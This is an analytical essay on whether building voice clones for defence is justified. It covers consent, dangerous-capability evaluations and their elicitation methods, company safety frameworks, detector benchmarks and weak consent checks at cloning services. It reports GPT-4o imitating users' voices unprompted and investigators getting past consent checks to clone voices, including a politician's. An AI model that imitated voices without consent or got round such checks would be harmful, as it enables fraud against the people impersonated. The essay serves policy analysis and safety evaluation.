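In the Lawfare article *Human Subjects Protection in the Era of Deepfakes*, Nishimura (2023) argues that the US Defense Department should treat its work on deepfakes as research on human subjects. The federal standard for such research, the Common Rule, defines a subject as any living person about whom researchers obtain, use, analyse or generate identifiable information. A person whose voice researchers copy would therefore count as a subject even if they never met her, and they would need her informed consent. Nishimura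 favours this protection because making a person appear to say things she never said can humiliate her and takes away some of her control over her own identity.

Nishimura also points out that an actor might agree to let a company use recordings of him to train its detector, and the company could then sell them to a government that wants to make deepfakes. It wouldn't have to ask him again, because the rules allow broad consent to later uses. She concedes that stricter consent rules would make the government do without data that adversaries can use.

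The Common Rule covers government-funded research, so it won't usually apply to a company testing its own staff, but it is still a sensible model. An executive who agrees to an exercise should know what the clone will say, who can use it and when the company will delete it. His assistant should have the same choice, though she may find it harder to refuse. In the interview study *It's not a representation of me* (2025), people listened to clones of their own voices. The researchers warned them that this could be distressing, were ready to stop and offered a debriefing. No one reported distress, and the precautions took little effort.

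Employers can't count on cloning services to check for consent. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reports that Consumer Reports examined six services and found that four had no meaningful barrier to cloning someone without permission.

Nishimura is mainly concerned with the person imitated, but the employee who takes the call raises a harder problem, because asking him to agree to a particular call in advance would spoil the test. His employer can still tell all staff that simulated calls will happen during the year, explain each one as soon as it ends and keep the results out of performance reviews. The employer should also limit the scripts. A fake finance director who wants an invoice paid is an acceptable test for an accounts department. Imitating an employee's daughter in tears would put far more pressure on him, but no employer has a good enough reason to do that.

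### When a demonstration adds knowledge

A demonstration is most useful when the result is uncertain and someone will act on it. A bank that has just replaced its voice check doesn't know whether the new one accepts clones, and the bank can change the system if it does. A company with a callback rule doesn't know whether its accounts team will follow the rule under pressure. Del Valle's calls to her relatives also added a little knowledge, because they knew her voice well and the listening studies had used unfamiliar voices.

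By contrast, another experiment showing that strangers often accept clones would mostly repeat what is known. People who haven't heard about voice cloning still need a warning, but warning them doesn't require deceiving them. *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake* (Brice, 2024) describes how Assaf Keren of the software company Qualtrics warned his colleagues. He spent $20 on a video of the company's president as an evil AI from the future, who told them about fake voices and faces. Hardly anyone could have mistaken it for the president.

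A better generator would add little to most of these demonstrations. The listeners in Lavan's experiments could barely tell clones from real voices, so a better clone could hardly have lowered their accuracy further. A better generator could make more difference in live calls to close relatives. But a defender who built one good enough to fool relatives would have created a tool that would be very useful to people who make fake kidnapping calls.

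## Do dangerous-capability evaluations justify creating the capability?

AI developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test their own models for dangerous abilities. These evaluations usually measure what an existing model can do, so they don't justify training a voice cloner to see how good it gets. A company could argue that somebody has to find out whether such a generator is possible before criminals do, but it would have to justify the training separately from the practice of testing existing models.

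### From threat model to decision

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing general-purpose AI models for skills such as hacking, weapons design and manipulation. Models can pick up these skills in training even if nobody intends it, so a developer who doesn't test may not know that its model has them. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining copies of themselves) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

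An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how the AI would help. One threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The AI counts as dangerous if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

Testers choose tasks that stand in for the harm, since they can't ask a model to help release a real pathogen. OpenAI asks models questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Shevlane and colleagues describe a manipulation test called Make-me-say, in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. These tasks are rough substitutes, because a model that succeeds at Make-me-say might still fail to persuade anyone to make a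 bank transfer.

The next step is elicitation, or drawing out the model's best performance. A model can look safer than it is if it refuses the task or the testers prompt it badly. OpenAI tests its models at their highest settings, with the best supporting software, and in a version that rarely refuses. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because attackers could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This caution is reasonable, since GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers.

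The developer compares the result with a threshold, ideally one chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". A group of senior staff recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

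An evaluation of impersonation could follow the same steps. Suppose a laboratory has trained a general voice assistant, and its threat model is a stranger who has ten seconds of someone's public speech and wants to fool that person's bank. The testers recruit volunteers who agree to be cloned, lift the assistant's usual restrictions, ask it to copy each volunteer, and play the results to listeners and to a bank's test system. In Barrington's experiment, the typical listener already took a commercial clone for the real speaker about 83% of the time, so a similar score would show little added danger. A better threshold would be success at something existing tools do badly, such as fooling a close relative in a live conversation. If the assistant crossed that threshold, the laboratory could keep the restrictions and tighten access, and at no point would it have to train the assistant to clone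 better.

### Measuring an ability and creating one

The laboratory in this example trained its assistant for other reasons, so the cloning ability exists whether or not anyone tests it. The laboratory still has to justify the training, but it can point to the assistant's other uses. It needs the defensive-need argument only if it trains a model to clone voices in order to study the result, because the study is then the reason the ability exists.

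Elicitation blurs this boundary, because a version of a model that never refuses is more dangerous than the one the public gets, and fine-tuning can add abilities as well as reveal them. Shevlane and colleagues judge such cases by how much original work the dangerous version took. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model by a standard method learns what a competent attacker could do with the same model. If the work would count as a research contribution, they consider it arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, the virus experiments to which Evans and Selgelid applied their tests. They suggest that such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

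The same distinction between measuring and creating a capability applies to voice cloning. A laboratory is still measuring when it lifts a restriction on which voices a model may use, or fine-tunes the model with a published method, though it should guard or delete the altered copy. A laboratory that invents a method for making a voice clone fool the imitated person's mother throughout a long conversation is creating a capability, even if it calls the work elicitation.

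A Google DeepMind study of AI manipulation (2026) shows that testers can learn a lot without creating a new capability. The study randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly steered towards manipulation, an AI without that steering, or a comparison group with no AI. It measured their attitudes before and after, then debriefed them. The design relies on varying the model's instructions, so it doesn't require a model specially trained to manipulate.

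### Voice tests in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that handles text, images and sound and can hold a spoken conversation. More than 100 outside testers examined versions of it from March to June 2024, and impersonation was among the risks they looked for. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked to. This is a good argument for testing general models, since customers could otherwise have been the first to discover the behavior.

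OpenAI limited the ability in two ways. It trained the model to answer only in preset voices made with voice actors. It also built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if it doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, and 96% of its alarms in English and 95% in other languages were correct. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

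The perfect detection rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report the number of clips or define a "meaningful" departure. The classifier's task is also easier than that of a bank's deepfake detector, since it only has to recognise a known voice in one model's output. Like a watermark, it can't help a bank detect fake calls made with other software.

The results measure the safeguard, and OpenAI gives no figure for how closely an unrestricted GPT-4o could copy a voice. That figure would matter if someone stole the model, but OpenAI could restrict the voices without knowing it, and didn't have to make the model a better mimic first. For the wider tests, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its separate cloning model, to turn written questions into speech. This required a variety of voices, but not a convincing copy of any particular person.

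OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, gives less detail. Internal and external testers began before the models had any safety training and ran two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. They turned off the surrounding product's protections, which made this a stricter test of the models themselves. OpenAI reports that the models followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so it focused on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance.

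It gives no figures for this finding. Compliance by default could mean that the models were unable to copy a voice or that they could but didn't. An outsider assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model would need to know which.

### Do safety frameworks treat impersonation as a severe risk?

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a separate risk category for imitating a particular person. The nearest is persuasion, which OpenAI tracked until it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI now reserves its closest tracking for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided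 that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and said it would handle persuasion through product rules and investigations of misuse.

Voice cloning would also have trouble qualifying, because Google's researchers were already cloning voices from a few seconds of speech in 2018 and the harm mostly comes as separate frauds. But it could still contribute to a larger attack. OpenAI mentions social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information, as one step in attacks that an AI might carry out without human direction. OpenAI studies that ability but tracks it less closely than the others.

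OpenAI (2026) partly reversed course in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory. It has set graded risk levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand.

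Google DeepMind also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add harm on a severe scale. This is a poor measure of cloning, because a model could copy a voice perfectly without being persuasive, or manipulate people very effectively in a stock voice.

Even the lower threshold in OpenAI's governance framework is far above the losses from a typical fraud. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Arup lost $25.6 million, about a fortieth of that sum, to fake colleagues on a video call. All the losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short even if a single incident had caused them. Impersonation can still be a serious problem, but a company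 can't claim that these frameworks require it to build a voice cloner.

### Can evaluations make things worse?

Supporters of evaluations argue that nobody can prepare for an ability they don't know about. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends testing during and immediately after training, though it concedes that the methods were at an early stage. Shevlane and colleagues want the results to inform decisions about training, release and security, and to warn governments and other developers. GPT-4o's unexpected imitations support the case for evaluations. A specialised voice cloner is different because its builder knows from the start what it is for.

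Shevlane and colleagues also acknowledge that a dataset made to test a dangerous skill can be used to train it, and that a method of eliciting the skill may work for criminals too. If a laboratory records which of its clones fooled a bank and which failed, the bank could use the records to improve its checks, but a thief could also use them to learn what gets through. Shevlane and colleagues recommend caution about sharing such material, which reduces the risk but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

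Publishing a result can also advertise the ability. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was arguably that it could be built at all. They suggest that developers could tell each other when a model passes a high threshold without giving details. This worry is weaker for ordinary voice cloning, which companies advertise openly, but it would apply to a cloner that could do something new.

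Other critics doubt that the results would ever stop a company. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's rewritten framework, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the company hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds improvements in Google's latest version but objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

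Some of the rules give these critics good reason to worry. To limit misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on a model's use only before outside release, not before further development, though it does require security for the model's weights. It can also count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to think that releasing its own similar model adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

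This is marginal-risk reasoning, which can lead to a bad result even when each step is sound. Suppose one company sells a voice cloner that checks for consent only by asking customers to tick a box. A second company can truthfully say that an equally weak check on its own cloner adds little danger, and a third can then cite both, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't rule it out.

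There is some evidence that evaluation results can lead a company to accept expensive delays, so the critics can't say that results never matter. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

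But the evaluation wasn't the only cause. OpenAI also cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. By November, it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests seem to have affected the pace and the precautions more than the decision to release. A firmer commitment would specify which result would stop the work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one such commitment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic made that promise in the first version of a policy it has since substantially rewritten.

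A company that builds a voice cloner as an evaluation should have to say in advance what result would make it stop. If the company would take a weak clone as proof that the system is safe to sell, and a strong one as proof that customers need the company's detector, the test can't inform its decision about whether to continue.

### The older dispute in biodefence

Arms-control experts have argued for decades about whether defenders may build the weapons they want to defend against. The Biological Weapons Convention permits biological agents in types and quantities justified by protective or other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory may keep some anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protection.

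Three secret American projects became public in 2001. In Project Clear Vision, the CIA had a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested. In Project Bacchus, the Defense Department examined whether a small team could assemble a germ factory from commercial equipment without attracting attention. Project Jefferson was the work on vaccine-resistant anthrax that Miller and Selgelid discuss. The government maintained that the projects were defensive and therefore legal.

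*Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), by Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, warned that developing offensive techniques to assess a threat would look like a weapons programme to other countries and might encourage them to start their own. Leonard had helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention for the United States. The counterargument is that a defender who knows only what an enemy has already used will be unprepared for the next attack. Both concerns are legitimate, so it matters what question a project answers.

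Clear Vision copied a known weapon, much as a bank does when testing its voice check with a tool that fraudsters use. Bacchus tested what attackers could achieve with ordinary equipment. For voice cloning, this is already known, because a reporter got past Chase's voice check with a $5-a-month tool in 2023. The fear of provoking rivals applies less to voice cloning, because fraudsters don't need to see a security company's secret cloner to become interested in the technology. Rival companies, however, might feel pressure to match it.

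In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani opposed experiments that create new flu strains able to spread between mammals. From past accidents, they estimated the chance of an infection at about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>). Most such infections might not spread, but one could start a pandemic. They argued that researchers could learn more, at less risk, by studying single viral proteins, comparing existing strains and developing vaccines that work against many kinds of flu.

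Defenders of the experiments answer that a protein in a dish can't show how a whole virus will spread. Evans's objection applies to this answer, because it assumes that the purpose is to learn about that virus rather than to protect people from flu. Vocoded speech, like a single protein, lets detector researchers study one part of the threat safely but doesn't show everything about the complete system.

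The comparison with viruses is weakest for accidents. An escaped virus can spread by itself, but someone has to run a leaked cloning model before it does anything. Copies of the model may remain available indefinitely, though, whereas an outbreak can die out. The flu experiments also produced strains that existed nowhere else, so they created a new danger and answered an open question. Building a voice cloner of ordinary quality does neither, though it might do both if the cloner were exceptionally good.

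### Claude Mythos Preview

A comparison with cybersecurity is more favourable to builders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company would give access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

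Anthropic had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers had fixed it by the time of the announcement. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. That figure counts all the flaws found, including any that remain unrepaired and therefore dangerous.

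Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. On that account, the company discovered a dangerous ability in a model with many other uses, then restricted access to it. The company used the defensive argument to justify its choice of who could use the model, not its decision to train it. Glasswing is therefore a much weaker precedent for training a specialised impersonation system than for limiting access to a general model.

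Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who found the announcement overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. At least one outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute, did test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

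Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that money. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws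 mattered.

The clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need most, while the added benefit to defenders was harder to measure. That skill also helps defenders, because writing a working exploit is a good way to prove that a flaw is real. But the pattern should worry anyone who wants to build a better voice cloner for defence. It would be easy to show that the cloner fools people, but it could again be hard to separate the protection it adds from the effect of detectors and callbacks funded at the same time.

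Glasswing's head start lasted about two months from its announcement. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Two months can still be valuable in software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. Human hearing can't be repaired that way against voice cloning. The closest equivalent to software is an automated voice check, which a bank can fix or switch off if a clone gets through.

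Voice cloning also differs in how many people need protection. Anthropic could reach a large share of the world's critical software through a few dozen organisations, but anyone with a phone can receive a cloned call. A head start is useful only if attackers don't yet have the tool, and they have had voice cloning for years. A company with a much better cloner could claim a new head start, but it would have to say what defenders should do with the time. If they should stop trusting voices and call customers back, banks can do that before anyone builds the better cloner.

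## When does the argument serve the seller?

A company that says it must make voice clones for defence may also want to sell the clones or protection against them. Customers therefore have a reason to look for evidence they can check, including what the company goes on to do, though its commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. OpenAI and Resemble AI have both explained their work on voice cloning partly in terms of safety, and their products have since moved in opposite directions.

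### OpenAI's Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first tested it internally on public and private recordings, and in summer 2023 began demonstrating it to policymakers. That September it started using the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies. In November it offered software developers six preset voices made from short recordings by professional actors.

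OpenAI was more cautious about letting customers create their own voice clones. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said that a small group of partners had been testing the feature since late 2023, but that the company would not release it widely yet. It urged banks to stop using customers' voices to authenticate them. It also made any broad release conditional on a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people.

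In a June 2024 post, OpenAI called its internal prototype "essential for our alignment and safety research" because it had informed the company's safeguards. But the post doesn't describe an experiment that required this prototype. Many of the safeguards were for OpenAI's own voice products and were needed because the company had decided to offer synthetic voices. That is a good reason to test a product before releasing it, but a company with no such product would not have needed the research.

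OpenAI's demonstrations to policymakers and advice to banks could help people outside the company. But a reporter's $5 clone had fooled Chase before the demonstrations began, so OpenAI could have made much the same point with an existing tool. OpenAI could reply that policymakers learned more from a developer's unreleased model because they could see what was coming. This is a fair defence of showing them the model, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build it.

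By October 2026, eligible OpenAI customers could create a voice from a recording. According to OpenAI's developer guide, they must upload a sample of the voice and a separate recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices don't match. Customers have to apply through the sales team, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

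On paper, this meets OpenAI's condition about the speaker's consent. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list, but OpenAI wanted one for broad release and still limits who can clone voices. A prominent person is also unlikely to record a consent sentence for an impostor.

OpenAI's earlier caution may have been sincere even though it later sold the feature. It held the feature back while ElevenLabs and others sold theirs to the public, and presumably lost some business by doing so. Its advice that banks stop accepting voices as proof of identity was sound whatever its motive. The advice also helped OpenAI, because a cloned voice can do less harm once banks follow it. OpenAI did not promise to wait until they had, and some banks were still accepting voices more than a year later.

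### Resemble AI leaves the cloning business

Zohaib Ahmed and a co-founder started Resemble AI in 2019 to generate voices for video games because studios could not record actors fast enough. In August 2026, Ahmed announced in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* that the company would take no new customers for voice generation and would concentrate on detecting fake audio, images and video. It would continue to serve existing customers, and its voice models would remain free to download. One of them, Chatterbox Turbo, clones a voice from five seconds of audio, according to The Decoder's *Resemble AI drops Chatterbox Turbo, an open-source text-to-speech model*. On its *Chatterbox Turbo* page in September, Resemble still invited visitors to try the model on the company's site and "ship straight to production".

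Ahmed attributes the change to the growing harm from deepfakes, but the timing also made commercial sense. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million investment in the detection company Modulate and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice checks a year by 2028. Giving up new cloning customers cost Resemble some revenue, but it may expect to earn more from detection.

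In support of the new detector, DETECT-World, Ahmed writes that understanding how to build voice models gives Resemble "a major advantage" in identifying their output. He also writes that DETECT-World looks for physical inconsistencies in a recording, not for the traces of known generators, and can therefore catch fakes from generators released after its training.

A detector could benefit from its engineers' experience with generators without relying on knowledge of particular ones. Engineers who have built several generators may know what generators in general get wrong, such as producing sounds that no human throat could make. Pindrop's head of product told NPR in *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* that the company checks for this by working out what vocal tract would have produced a sound. Its staff nicknamed one fraudster "Giraffe Man" because his voice would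 have required a seven-foot neck.

If both claims are true, however, they give Resemble little reason to build more generators. Its engineers already have the general knowledge, and other companies can hire people who have it. A detector that doesn't depend on traces of particular generators also benefits less from a steady supply of the company's own fakes. Resemble's decision to stop making new voice models for sale is consistent with this.

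Ahmed's evidence doesn't show whether the detector copes with later generators. He reports 99.5% accuracy, which matches DETECT-World's 99.47% in a ranking by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI. Podonos has used the same clips since May 2026, so all the fakes existed before DETECT-World entered the ranking in August. Some of them came from Resemble's own Chatterbox. To test how the detector handles later generators, an outside team would have to use ones released after Resemble finished training it.

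### Who ran the test?

Sellers of audio detectors typically report accuracy of around 99%. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that buyers can't compare these figures because each seller chooses its own recordings and threshold. Resemble's *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results* raises similar objections, then reports that Resemble ranked first.

In 2024, NPR tested three sellers' detectors on recordings it chose itself. It took short clips from radio stories by three of its reporters and used the cloning service PlayHT to make fakes of the same reporters saying the same words, for a total of 84 clips. Pindrop's detector got three wrong. AI or Not's got about half wrong, mostly by missing fakes. After NPR told AI or Not which service had made the fakes, the company released an updated model that caught most of them but also flagged more real voices.

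A third product, AI Voice Detector, got 20 of the 84 clips wrong, an accuracy of 76%. At the time, the company counted a clip as fake if it scored 60% or more. After speaking to NPR, the company began to label scores between 20% and 80% "inconclusive". Most of the scores did not change, but the detector now got 5 clips wrong and 47 right, with 32 inconclusive. Its accuracy on the clips it classified was therefore about 90%. Labeling uncertain clips inconclusive can be good practice, but a buyer who saw only the 90% would not know that the product gave no verdict on more than a third of the clips. The company also removed from its website a claim that the tool was more than 90% accurate.

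Podonos runs a much larger test, with 2,262 real clips and as many fakes from about 25 generators. It keeps the labels private so that sellers can't train on the answers. In November 2026, three employees of Neural Defend, which sells detectors, published a paper about their company's first place in the October ranking. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) also reproduces commercial results from the ranking.

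| Detector | Accuracy | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Neural Defend |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | deetech.ai |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | Resemble AI |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% | Podonos |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | Pindrop |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | Podonos |
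| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | Podonos |

Neural Defend's detector made three errors and deetech.ai's made 20. Selvarajan and colleagues calculate that a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But their calculation assumes the test was sound, and the last column of the table gives some reason to doubt that.

Podonos queried sellers' detectors itself for three of the 18 commercial entries, then retired the software it used. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* explains that sellers now run their own detectors on the clips and email the verdicts. Podonos can't tell from the verdicts whether a seller used the product that its customers get. The real clips come from three public collections, so a dishonest seller could identify some by looking them up, and an honest one may have trained on the same collections. Nothing suggests that Neural Defend cheated,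 but Podonos could rule out cheating by running the detectors itself and recording new speech.

Since October, sellers have also been able to see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Of the 15 commercial entries that sellers ran themselves, 12 scored at least 95%, compared with one of the three that Podonos ran. The sellers that ran their own tests may have better or newer detectors, but companies with poor detectors also have little reason to take part.

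Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their company submitted its own predictions. They also note that the clips are all in English and that Podonos has not yet published results for the versions that simulate phone lines. Those are the results a bank needs most. Suppose a million calls include 100 clones. If the detector really flagged only 0.1% of genuine callers on the phone and caught every clone, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 would be for a clone. If it had a 2% equal error rate (EER), flagging 2% of genuine callers and missing 2% of clones, only one alarm in 205 would be for a clone.

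The paper's conclusion that academic detectors can't replace a commercial one is too strong. Most of the open detectors in the ranking were trained on old datasets, and the ranking leaves out the recent ones by Huang's and Lin's teams. Pella Research's pellav2, which anyone can download, scored 95.82%, ahead of Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender.

Pindrop has advertised that its technology "can reach 99% accuracy". It got 96% of NPR's clips right, but three errors in such a small sample are not strong evidence against the claim. Podonos's larger sample provides stronger evidence, because Pindrop made 224 errors where 99% accuracy would have meant about 45. A detector may well reach 99% on some recordings, so the claim could be true and still mislead a buyer whose recordings are different.

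Sellers also interpret rankings in their own favor. Sennhauser writes in *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency* that Podonos's benchmark confirms that his company, Aurigin AI, "leads the field" in accuracy. Podonos wrote that Aurigin and Resemble "both lead the field". Resemble's accuracy was higher, and Aurigin did not come first in any of the five rankings from May to October.

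Podonos had a business relationship with Resemble before it ranked Resemble's detector first. Resemble had used its evaluation service to compare Chatterbox with ElevenLabs' voices, according to a Podonos case study. There is no sign of favouritism, and Podonos later ranked two other companies above Resemble, but the relationship is still relevant when a seller cites the ranking as independent.

*Speech DF Arena* (2026), an academic ranking, uses 14 public datasets, so other researchers can repeat its tests, but sellers can also train on the data. A buyer would learn most from an outside tester who obtains the product as an ordinary customer, runs it on unpublished recordings and reports every result. NPR came fairly close to this with 84 clips, and a group of banks could afford many more.

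### Partnerships with cloning companies

A company that sells detectors can get fakes without building a generator. Reality Defender gets them from ElevenLabs under an agreement that covers existing and future models. Biometric Update, citing Reality Defender's blog, reports that the agreement has supplied over 295 hours of synthetic speech, about 20% of the company's training data. Reality Defender says the partnership made it ten times more efficient at generating data and extended its detector to more languages and accents.

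None of these figures measures accuracy. In a test by Podonos, Reality Defender's service missed only 3.6% of the fakes but flagged more than half of the real clips. The test may understate the service's accuracy, because Podonos used the default threshold and many of the clips were very short. A Reality Defender system had an equal error rate of 5.5% in the ASVspoof 5 contest, so a different threshold might have given a much better result. Still, a shortage of convincing fakes doesn't appear to have been the main problem on this test, so more recordings from ElevenLabs would not obviously reduce the false alarms.

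Pindrop has a similar arrangement with Respeecher, which clones voices for films and games and recreated Darth Vader's for a *Star Wars* series. In its announcement, Pindrop says the companies will share research tools and data, particularly on real-time voice conversion, which turns a caller's voice into someone else's during the call. Pindrop gives no figures for how much they will share or how much detection will improve. It praises Respeecher's consent policies and its own accuracy, so the announcement is useful advertising for both companies.

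How much these partnerships help the public depends partly on who else gets the samples. Any detector company can buy clips from ElevenLabs' current models, but only a partner can train on clips from an unreleased model. If ElevenLabs gave only one detector company that access, its customers would be protected before other banks were. Giving the same recordings to every serious detector company would protect more people and would probably cost ElevenLabs little.

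### Consent checks at cloning companies

A company that shares samples generously can still leave its own product open to abuse. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required them to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

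Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, which is harder to fake. NBC Miami reports that Resemble required a live recording, but that the investigators got past this requirement with recorded audio. A clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble, and the other four companies charged nothing.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small, relied partly on what companies reported about themselves and did not get answers from all of them. These limits hardly affect the finding about tick boxes, because the investigators used the products themselves. They matter more for precautions that customers can't see. For example, ElevenLabs replied that it screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, but a test with one employee's voice could not show how well either measure works.

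ElevenLabs has added its watermark to much of its audio, but the watermark doesn't stop anyone from cloning a voice. Resemble has closed its cloning service to new customers, though anyone can still use its free models.

Speechify has added a step that asks the speaker to read a script. The advocacy group Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA published tests of this step in a July 2026 complaint to American regulators. According to the *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify did not check whether the speaker had read the right words, and it accepted an uploaded file in place of a reading. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

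The complaint gives one side of a dispute, but a regulator could easily repeat its tests. The group argues that presenting an ineffective check as a real protection deceives customers. OpenAI's guide describes a system that compares the words and the voice, so better checks are technically possible. A company that sells clones without such a check has probably decided that the cost or the inconvenience to customers is too high, and it can't blame that decision on defenders' needs.

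### What sellers can say in reply

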